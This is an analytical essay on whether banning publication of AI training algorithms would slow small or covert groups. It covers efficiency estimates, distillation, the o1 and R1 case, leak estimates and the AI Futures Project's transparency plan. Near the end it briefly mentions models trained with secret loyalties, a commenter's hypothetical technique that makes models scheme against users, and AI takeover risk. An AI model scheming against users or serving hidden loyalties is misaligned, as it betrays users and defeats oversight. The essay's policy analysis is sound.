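Part of the gap between three and the higher numbers comes from real progress that the 2024 study did not try to measure. Epoch AI's essay lists individual post-training methods that each improved models as much as using five to thirty times the training compute would have. Such methods can make a model much better at answering questions without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia text.

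Catch-up may also be faster than progress by the leading companies. Followers know that a capability is possible, and they can learn from the leader's model as well as its methods, most directly through distillation, which means training on the leader's outputs. In 2025, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of the final training run. Scher included them because developers will normally use whatever models already exist. Scher's approach is more relevant to a small group that wants a known capability, provided that the group can use a stronger model. A covert project that no company will serve might progress more slowly.

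Some of the catch-up figure is probably an artefact, because if the first model to reach a level was wasteful, its successors look extremely efficient. In Scher's example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of his levels. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later, and Epoch AI estimates that it used far less compute, although nobody had invented a much better method in between. A critic suggested in the comments that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both and got a weighted average of 44-fold, with the median unchanged at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

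The critic still thought that Scher's method overestimates progress, because newer developers are more likely to tune their models to popular benchmarks and the test questions may have leaked into their training data. But the critic agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. The critic forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model of September 2025, would fall about thirteenfold over the next year, and Scher forecast twentyfold. These forecasts are fairly close, given how far apart the headline numbers are.

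Another problem is that a single yearly rate assumes all developers are equally skilled. Epoch AI's essay reports researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that this assumption could bias the 2024 estimate in either direction, and could mean that true progress was up to nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress shared across the industry from the advantages of particular companies and models. It finds that shared progress reduced compute requirements by a factor of about 7.5, or 11 under different assumptions, while the training compute of the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Differences between individual models were much larger than the shared gains. In one version of the analysis, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 186 times less compute than one at the 10th. A trend based on the models that needed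 the least compute may therefore partly reflect when unusually efficient models happened to appear.

These problems make sixtyfold a poor central estimate, but they do not justify an estimate as low as threefold for catch-up progress. Around tenfold or twentyfold is plausible for a follower who can learn from existing models, and closer to threefold for pre-training alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that estimates of the rate still differ by an order of magnitude. He uses the rate to model whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more compute or more human researchers. Progress accelerates this way in 49% of his simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. If such an acceleration began, every estimate in the table would be too low for the years that followed.

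### Gains that depend on scale

These estimates all use the same rate for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They define the gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) to match the performance the old one reaches with C. A new method helps all developers equally if f is constant, and helps large developers more if f rises with C.

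Gundlach and colleagues first removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an older type of model, but the measured advantage was only 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, whereas the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade.

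To look for the missing gains, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. LSTMs were standard before 2017, and transformers replaced them and underlie today's chatbots. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only twentyfold, which is less than hardware improved over a similar period.

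Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large budgets much more than those with small ones. This is less reassuring about small groups than it seems, because the small budgets in these experiments are tiny. Under the assumptions used earlier for the H100, a single chip would perform 10¹⁶ operations in about 40 seconds. A cluster of 16 H100s, the smallest that one treaty proposal would monitor, could perform 1.3 × 10²² in about 38 days. By these estimates, a group just below the monitoring limit would get most of the gains that the leading developers of 2023 did.

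Scale dependence makes it risky to extrapolate savings from one scale to another. If a company reports a tenfold saving on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a group limited to 10²³ FLOP might save much less with the same method, or nothing. Ho and colleagues made a related point in 2024. They had not directly observed a 10,000-fold saving in their data, and they warned that their results were not compelling evidence that modern methods would let extremely small models match much larger ones. The 216,000-fold fall at the start of this section is an extrapolation of this kind.

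The experiments also have serious limits. The largest transformers had 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their trends over several orders of magnitude of compute. They left out everything after 2023, all of post-training, and improvements in training data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because the industry was building ever larger models. Researchers who could not get more compute might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress, because developers would be unable to exploit or even discover the methods that need scale. But if researchers found those methods because the industry was scaling up,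 the same limits could redirect research towards the methods that are most useful on small clusters.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* offers some evidence that small models have improved for reasons beyond scale. In one comparison of small, efficient models, the later model used less compute but scored slightly higher, 18.0% compared with 16.6%. The improvement came from shared progress and the company's own methods. But at the frontier, extra compute explains most of the gain.

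If Gundlach and colleagues are right about past progress, a publication ban would have come too late for the most important methods. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling are already public, and anyone who obtains more hardware can get the larger gains they bring at larger scale without reading any new papers.

### Cheaper access without better algorithms

Other trends also make AI capabilities cheaper to obtain, and a ban on publishing algorithms would not affect most of them. The most familiar is better hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. Pilz and colleagues add that chips designed for less precise arithmetic, which works well for AI, brought a further gain of up to tenfold. Better chips don't change the number of operations a model needs, but they make each operation cheaper. If the number of operations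 falls threefold in a year and compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold, the cost of training the model falls 4.5-fold.

Many striking price comparisons combine the effects of better chips and better algorithms. Pilz and colleagues report, for example, that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites figures showing that the price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold in two years, but cautions that this is not directly comparable with an estimate of training efficiency. Competition also pushes such prices down. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes another study by Gundlach and colleagues, who looked only at open models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and found an algorithmic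 gain of about threefold a year.

Better training data may matter more than any of this. Epoch AI's essay argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from data that companies have filtered, bought or generated with other models. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient. According to the essay, changes in the models' design are unlikely to explain so much. A rule against publishing training algorithms would not stop anyone from buying or generating good data, though a broader rule might cover papers on how to select it.

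Distillation can greatly reduce the compute a follower needs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT and took about 3% of the compute. This saving is possible only because somebody else has already trained the larger model, and most estimates of training compute leave out the compute used to train it. Distillation alone doesn't let the follower surpass the original model. Since the basic technique is already public, governments would have to limit it by controlling who can use the strongest models and for what.

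A group that can download a model's weights doesn't need to train the model. The four-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for early 2026 is an average over many abilities, and companies could still hold back a model they considered dangerous. But if the lag stayed that short for a dangerous capability, catch-up progress would hardly matter. Even if compute requirements fell sixtyfold a year, they would fall only about fourfold in four months, so a group with a thousandth of the leader's compute could download the capability long before it could train it. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

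Finally, users can get more from a model by giving it more compute when they run it. Reasoning models use this extra compute to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to such models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, although each answer takes more compute. This makes training look more efficient than it is, because some of the computation has moved to inference. In Scher's comparison, the newer Qwen model took less compute to train but cost more to use, since it produced much longer answers.

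Scher thinks inference costs rarely matter for catastrophic misuse. He cites a study in which AI models wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which most criminals could afford. His critic replied that today's models are still far from catastrophic capabilities, and that inference costs matter for the hardest tasks they can now perform. Barnett suggests that a dangerous task requiring an enormous amount of inference might only be feasible on large clusters that governments already monitor. A publication ban could delay new reasoning methods, but it would not prevent anyone from running an existing model for longer.

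### From benchmark scores to dangerous capabilities

None of the studies in the table measures the compute needed for a dangerous capability. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues measures text prediction, and the later ones measure average performance on benchmarks that lean towards mathematics, reasoning and programming. The compute needed to help someone carry out a biological attack could fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed for these tasks.

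Some evidence suggests that AI abilities do not all improve at the same rate. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that one overall number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but Claude models did better than it predicted on a programming test and worse on a test with images. Because the skills needed for cyberattacks overlap with programming, an average might understate progress in this area by a developer who concentrates on code. Progress in biology is harder to judge because written questions are a poor test of the practical skills needed for laboratory work. Benchmark tuning could also make a model trained with little compute look equal to one trained with much more, even if it remains much worse at long or unfamiliar tasks.

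Predicting when a small group could train a dangerous system requires knowing how much compute that system takes today, as well as how fast the requirement is falling. If it takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, the problem is distant if the requirement falls threefold a year, but urgent if it falls twentyfold. For some specialised tools, the requirement may already be so low that the rate makes no difference. Pilz and colleagues warn that models predicting how pathogens interact with their hosts could help in developing biological weapons without large training costs. For comparison, they put AlphaFold at only 10²⁰ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in about seven hours.

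## How much publication contributes to the fall

A better training method lowers a small group's compute requirement only once the group has the method. Premise 4 is that publication is a large part of how small groups get better methods. Testing this premise requires comparing how fast a small group's compute requirement falls now with how fast it would fall if researchers stopped publishing. Nobody can observe the second rate, so all the evidence is indirect.

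Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model of 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of that year. He counted a method only if the developers had used it in one of these models or one of their three predecessors. Of the 17 innovations he listed for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five, and outside researchers developed and published the other twelve. The outside share may be higher, because developers tend to cite their own organisation's work.

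This is good evidence that a capable developer relies heavily on published methods, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek would have done without them. Also, Barnett could list only methods that somebody had described publicly, so the count would miss any trick that DeepSeek learned from another company's former employee and never wrote down.

### Other ways to get a method

A group that can't read about a method has five other ways to get it:

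- It can discover the method independently.
- It can hire someone who knows it.
- It can steal it.
- It can work the method out from a product that uses it.
- It can have AI systems look for it.

Independent discovery is common among the leading companies. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that every frontier AI company regularly finds efficiency gains, often about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. Companies working on the same problems with similar chips probably find many of the same things. But this is weak evidence of what five people with 16 chips could find.

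No publication rule can remove the knowledge that researchers take with them when they change companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Among those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, who co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and other influential papers on efficiency, moved to OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

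These moves mostly carry ideas from one large company to another, or to a well-funded start-up. The people who move have little reason to join a criminal group, because they are paid so well that Nolan compares them to professional athletes. A state with a covert project could more plausibly recruit them, since it can offer money, appeal to patriotism or use threats.

Secrecy may itself push people to move. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that DeepMind began losing more staff at about the time it tightened its publication rules, which may have made the laboratory less attractive to people who wanted to do open research. DeepMind's staff also mentioned low morale and the value of shares in its competitors, so the rules may have played only a small part.

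A training method is easier to steal than a model. A thief has to copy a model's weights over a network or onto a drive, but many training methods fit on a page, and an employee can remember them.

### How much compute rediscovery takes

Barnett asked whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic research, but his data also show how much hardware a group would need to find methods for itself. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including the comparison models. He recorded the speed of the hardware separately, because some methods need many chips for a short time. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Several methods of this kind compute exactly the same result more efficiently, so nobody has to train a full model to check that they work.

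"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. Under the assumptions used earlier for the H100, a cluster of 16 H100s could repeat every training run in that paper in about three hours. FlashAttention, a 2022 method that speeds up training by moving less data inside the chip, took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take just under two days on the same cluster.

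Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half would have been possible if nobody could have used more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The result was about the same for a cap of eight H100s, half the size of the smallest cluster that any of the treaty proposals mentioned earlier would monitor. He thinks these figures overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully.

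A group below the monitoring limit would have enough hardware to rediscover about half of the methods in two recent models, but it would still need the ideas. Many teams produced these methods over most of a decade, and a covert group of ten people would have to do the work of all of them. The published compute totals also leave out failed experiments, which a reader of the paper doesn't have to repeat. If a team tried 50 ideas that failed for each one that worked, and each attempt used as much compute as the transformer paper, the whole search would take 16 H100s about six days. For a method of this size, then, the scarce resource is skilled people, and publication gives a small group the results of other people's work.

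Compute may become a bigger obstacle. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to around 1,000 H100s. Performing that many operations would take 16 H100s about eight years. A small group would then depend on publication much more than it does now. However, part of the growth probably occurred because researchers had more compute to use.

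The study also covers only the first paper on each method, not the later work that confirmed the method at large scale. It leaves out post-training and everything that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic never published.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides algorithmic advances into two kinds. Compute-independent advances give similar savings at every scale, while compute-dependent ones do little at small scale, or even make the model worse, but bring large savings in big training runs. A small group might therefore have the resources to test a compute-dependent advance and still draw the wrong conclusion about it.

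The study estimates from earlier papers that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, cut it by a factor of 7 to 11. It classes both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods it examined each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Josephson, who worked on the study, suggests in his account of it that compute-dependent advances produced "perhaps ~99%" of the total gain so far.

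Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models of two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, for 50,000 steps each. They measured how many steps an unmodified model needed to reach the same error as a modified one. A result of 2 means that the method halves the compute needed, and a result below 1 means that the method increases it.

| Method | Predicted type | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
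|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (stabilises training) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory in use) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares each word with fewer others) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their distinction, since the last two methods harmed the smaller model but barely harmed the larger one. This support is weak because neither method saved compute at either size, so the experiments never show a benefit from a compute-dependent advance. The supposedly compute-independent gains also shrank as the model grew, and the combined gain fell by nearly half. The results are inconsistent as well. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention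 both reached a lower error than the unmodified model, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the study's definition.

Critics also object that multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run, so a test of training efficiency can't show whether it works. Their more serious objection is that researchers first developed the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in experiments of roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of a current frontier run. Barnett's figure for the transformer is close to this. An advance can help large developers most and still take little compute to discover, as long as someone can predict from small experiments how the gain will grow with scale.

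Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, similarly argued to Josephson that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest ones. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which most outsiders cannot get. His point about outsiders is fair, but in making it he concedes that nobody needs a full frontier run to find these methods.

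Gundlach and colleagues, whose scaling experiments are better evidence that gains grow with compute, show that some of the measured progress needs no new discovery. When they compare ever larger mixture-of-experts models with the LSTMs of the early 2010s, the efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year, but over ordinary transformers it stays at twofold. The growth over LSTMs comes from using a known method with more compute.

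The value of publication to a small group therefore depends on how much compute it takes to find a method and how much it takes to benefit from one. A ban does little about methods that take little compute to find, because a competent group might find them anyway, or about methods that help only at a scale the group can't reach. Publication matters most for methods that only a large company has the compute to find but that work on a small cluster. None of these studies shows how common such methods are.

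Some supporters of restriction worry more about a single large discovery. They expect that someone experimenting with toy models will eventually find a much more efficient way for machines to learn and will post it online as a matter of routine, where thousands of people could use it. If they are right, the average paper's effect on the compute requirement matters much less than the effect of that one paper. A ban would have to stop it before anyone recognised its importance, and another researcher with a similar toy model could make the same discovery.

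### What happened with o1 and R1

Reasoning models are the fullest recent example of a secret method becoming public. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It announced that it had taught o1 to reason at length before answering by using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It also showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI did not explain how it had set up the rewards and, partly for competitive reasons, showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

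DeepSeek demonstrated its own reasoning model in November 2024. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, it released R1 with open weights and a paper describing the method. R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests.

The method was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave its V3 model problems with answers a computer program could check, and rewarded it for getting them right. In a first version of R1, this alone raised accuracy on a well-known American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The reinforcement-learning algorithm came from a paper DeepSeek had published almost a year earlier.

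OpenAI kept its method secret and still lost most of its lead within about four months. The product proved that the approach worked, and OpenAI named the general technique in its announcement. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, and a ban on papers would not have prevented it unless the ban also covered product announcements. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek has denied copying reasoning examples from them. If OpenAI was right, the case shows the effect of access to a product more than that of independent research.

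DeepSeek, however, had far more computing power than a small covert group would have. Sanderson and colleagues report that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The same training would take about twenty years on sixteen of these chips. The case therefore shows that secrecy gives little protection against a well-equipped competitor.

Publication mattered more for everyone else. Within days of R1's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported reproducing the basic effect in a small model, on a number puzzle, for about $30. Others could have run such an experiment before January, and a few researchers were trying, but until the paper came out they didn't know which of several more complicated ideas was the right one.

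It is hard to say how much of the later spread came from the paper, because DeepSeek released the weights on the same day. It also released smaller models, trained on R1's answers, that anyone could download. For premise 4, the case suggests that publication helps weaker followers a lot but the strongest ones only a little, and that open weights may help even more.

### What the leading laboratories still publish

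A ban can only hold back what people would otherwise publish, and the leading companies already publish much less than they used to. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the change to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, after which OpenAI and much of the industry kept their training procedures secret.

Google DeepMind was slower to restrict publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the report, which described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. DeepMind also began to hold back strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher in the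 same report, who could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing.

Six months is a substantial delay in this field. If the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, it falls about threefold in six months. But R1 appeared only 130 days after o1, so a determined competitor may find the method before a six-month embargo ends.

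The drop in DeepMind's output seems to have begun before the Financial Times report. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, finds some evidence that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at DeepMind. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of experimental papers with at least one industry author at five large AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had clearly declined by 2024. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Semafor reported in January 2026 that companies were keeping private what they might once have shared, and that this was slowing the exchange of ideas that helped the field grow. If so, voluntary secrecy already has some of the effect that supporters of a ban want.

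Other figures suggest instead that industry is publishing more. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the number of AI preprints written entirely by people in industry roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024 and rose by another 20% in 2025. The number of papers with authors from both industry and universities grew by about half in each of those years. Both sets of findings can be true, because the number of preprints can grow while industry's share of conference papers shrinks, and because "industry" includes thousands of firms that will never train a frontier model. Neither measure shows whether the papers contain the most important methods, since a company could publish more papers than ever while withholding a method that cut its compute needs tenfold.

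Most of what a ban would withhold therefore comes from universities, smaller firms and the developers of open-weight models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* lists Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China among the main sources of open weights, and notes that Google and OpenAI have released some open models. Some open-weight developers also explain their methods. Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 partly because their developers had described the training in unusual detail. An American ban would not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing such details.

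### How much would leak anyway

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published rough estimates of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak to covert projects under three arrangements meant for a treaty between the United States and China.

Under full transparency, developers would publish almost all their research at once, including code, and withhold only model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details. Under filtered release, researchers would work inside a guarded site but could go home, and auditors would send out edited reports. Under strict security, researchers and auditors would live on the site and could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside. The project's estimates are 67% for full transparency, 47% for filtered release and 14% for strict security.

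Even full transparency doesn't pass on everything, because some kinds of progress are hard to communicate. A new model design or a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, takes a few pages to explain. Other improvements spread poorly even when the developer is willing to share them:

- huge collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which somebody has to build and store
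- software and chips designed to work together, which are of little use to anyone with different chips
- methods that need a large amount of compute before they bring any benefit

The project wants a treaty to steer companies towards these kinds of progress and towards using more compute, so that less progress reaches covert projects. It still recommends full transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about leaks.

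To illustrate the percentages, suppose the compute requirement at the leading companies falls tenfold a year, a covert project discovers nothing itself, and the leak applies to the logarithm of the fall. The project's compute requirement then falls each year by a factor of 10 raised to the power of the share that leaks.

| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Covert project's yearly fall | Time for a thousandfold fall |
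|---|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | 67% | 4.7-fold | 4.5 years |
| Filtered release | 47% | 3.0-fold | 6.4 years |
| Strict security | 14% | 1.4-fold | 21 years |

The large gain comes from confining the researchers. Under an ordinary publication ban, they would still go home every evening and could change jobs freely, so more would leak than under filtered release. By these estimates, a ban would add less than two years to the time a covert project needs for a thousandfold fall in compute requirements, and even less if companies' existing secrecy has already brought the share below 67%. A covert project that could halve compute requirements each year through its own research would reach a thousandfold fall in about ten years, regardless of security elsewhere.

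These numbers are a weak basis for policy. The AI Futures Project calls them very rough, says its members are not security experts, and invites security experts to make their own forecasts. The estimates also concern covert projects run by states, which have spies and large budgets. A small criminal group would probably get much less from staff and theft, so it would lose a larger share of its progress if publication stopped.

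### When AI systems do the research

Automated discovery of training methods may come to matter most among the other routes. If AI systems can find these methods by themselves, a covert group could use a model to search for the ideas that unpublished papers would have contained. The half of Barnett's innovations that fit on eight H100s would be natural targets, since the model could run many small experiments in a row, each giving a quick result. A publication ban would then be nearly pointless for methods of that size.

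How near this is depends partly on which models the group can get. Fortune (2026) reported in August that some open-source Chinese models were outperforming Google's. A covert group can therefore use an open-weight model as a research assistant nearly as good as those at the leading companies, and nobody can withdraw it. But benchmark scores are a poor guide to research ability, because a model may write excellent code and still be bad at choosing which ideas to test.

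Automated research also needs compute, both for the experiments and for the AI researchers. A critic of the study by Sanderson and colleagues informally estimates that a company with a fifth of its present compute and the same human staff would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. If AI systems did all the research, the same cut would slow progress by a factor of about 3.5. On this estimate, automation would make a chip shortage more harmful to research than it is now.

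In one version of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, while the rest of the world uses some 100 million for AI research. Applying the informal estimate to a gap that large is a big extrapolation, but if it held, the covert project's own research would be about ten times slower than everyone else's with human researchers and about sixty times slower with automated ones. A group with 16 chips would be much further behind.

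Automated research makes a ban look more urgent. If automated laboratories produced new methods far faster than a covert group could, the group would depend on outside research for almost all of its progress, and each published method would save it more work. AI systems also make papers easier to use. A group that lacks the skill to turn a technical paper into working code can ask a model to do it, so publication now helps people it would not have helped a few years ago.

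The leading companies are the least likely to publish once their research is automated, because methods that speed it up would be so valuable to them. A ban would matter mainly for universities and open-weight developers that had similar research systems and still wanted to share their results. For the open-weight developers, a ban on papers alone would leave a large gap, because an open-weight model that is good at AI research gives a covert group both the model's existing abilities and a way to look for new methods.

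## What restricting publication would cost

Premise 5 is that restricting publication would slow dangerous progress and prevent more harm than it causes. The most serious challenge to this premise comes from the AI Futures Project, which accepts much of the rest of the argument. Its *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a detailed scenario, written as a recommendation, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and developers publish nearly every algorithm they discover in the meantime.

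### Total research transparency

The project calls this policy "total research transparency". Companies would train models and run experiments in monitored research data centres, while finished models would mostly run in separate ones. Anyone could see the code, model designs and experimental results almost immediately, and could buy time on the same chips and test unfinished models. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other details would stay inside the research data centres, hidden even from the companies' own researchers.

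The research data centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second to make the weights harder to steal. At that speed, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a one-terabyte model, roughly the size of today's top open models, and a public database would record all outgoing data. A one-page training method could be sent out in a fraction of a second, so the project doesn't try to contain it. Instead, treaty members would limit the discovery of new methods and steer companies towards improving their models by adding chips.

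The project compares this policy with three others:

| Option | What outsiders learn | New training runs | Can outsiders check safety claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, code and results | Allowed | Yes, in detail |
| Filtered transparency | Edited reports, and whatever researchers remember when they go home | Allowed | Depends on the editing |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay on the site | Allowed | No |
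| Shutdown | Little, because large-scale AI research stops | Banned | There are no new models to check |

An ordinary publication ban resembles filtered transparency without the guarded site. The project accepts that, under its own policy, about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects, because it considers poor regulation a greater danger than the leaks.

Some of its other estimates support this judgement indirectly. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that a covert project would secretly match top human experts before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the treaty would dissolve or seriously degrade by then at about 50%. The 10% estimate already allows for covert projects reading the published research, but it also assumes that the treaty keeps most chips away from them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate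 that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Nobody traces chips that thoroughly today, so these figures do not show that publication is safe under present rules.

### Oversight, racing and concentrated power

The project's main reason for openness is that outsiders could check companies' safety claims. When methods are secret, a few officials must decide which are acceptable, and the only experts with current knowledge work for the companies those officials regulate.

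A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes a mild version of this problem on the blog Planned Obsolescence. While preparing a report on the risk that companies could lose control of their models, METR had to show how every question it asked related to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but it could not ask for a detailed description of the training process. A friend of the researcher compared the exercise to a security audit in which the auditor never sees the building's blueprints and has to ask whether any doors might be unlocked. For months, only a small group within METR could see all the answers. Once a wider range of people could discuss them, they raised many points the group had missed.

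This is good first-hand evidence that secrecy hinders safety work. However, a law could ban publication and still give evaluators full access. The METR researcher thinks a system of outside auditors is the most likely outcome and could achieve a lot, though less than full openness. The project replies that governments may choose the wrong experts. Rival companies would gladly expose each other's recklessness, but they share an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry. Auditors are also a poor substitute for open discussion when nobody yet knows what to look for.

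Most people who could do safety research work outside the leading companies, and the project wants them to have the newest models and evidence. A publication ban would make it harder for them to keep up with current practice. For example, someone who studies how a model's internal activity produces its answers needs to know the model's design. If companies moved to a secret design, academics would be studying an obsolete one. Open-weight models reduce this problem as long as they resemble the private ones.

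The project also expects openness to weaken the incentive to race. Companies compete largely through secret algorithms, so each has a reason to develop a risky method before its rivals do. Its example is "neuralese", reasoning that a model carries out in numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers would prefer to keep the reasoning readable, but each company fears that a competitor will switch to neuralese first. If every company had to share its methods immediately, it would gain much less from being first.

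Readers who discussed the scenario online were less sure. A company could still profit from being the first to use a method, even if everyone learned of it the same day. Researchers might also work harder for the recognition that publishing brings, as they did at DeepMind and in OpenAI's early years. According to one commenter, one of the scenario's authors found this second point compelling when a podcast host raised it, and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithms would have to come from regulation. That means openness restrains a race mainly when somebody also limits the research, which no government does now.

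Another commenter doubts that regulators could make such restrictions work, and imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. By the time American regulators have begun talks with their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. A month later, testers find signs that the technique makes models more inclined to scheme against their users, but world leaders are busy with other disputes. The commenter guesses that such a system could slow progress by a factor of two at most.

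The project's other major reason is that a company or government with much better AI than everyone else could dominate the rest. It could also secretly train its models to serve its own interests, which would be especially dangerous once armies and ministries relied on them. Published algorithms help other companies and countries catch up, and a public record of each training step makes secret loyalties much harder to build into a model unnoticed. A publication ban would make it harder to catch up and easier to hide such loyalties, unless it came with strong inspection rights.

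Spreading power has its own dangers. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, worries that the plan would bring China level with the United States in algorithms and much closer in chips. If the treaty then failed, China might win the race that followed, and he thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still considers this objection far from decisive, because he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

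Participants disagreed most sharply over the risk that someone publishes an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. To prevent this, one commenter wanted only researchers with security clearance to learn advanced methods, with severe penalties for passing them on. American and Chinese officials would work inside each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm, and either could run it without the other's knowledge. The first commenter agreed that this would still be terrible, but valued any delay.

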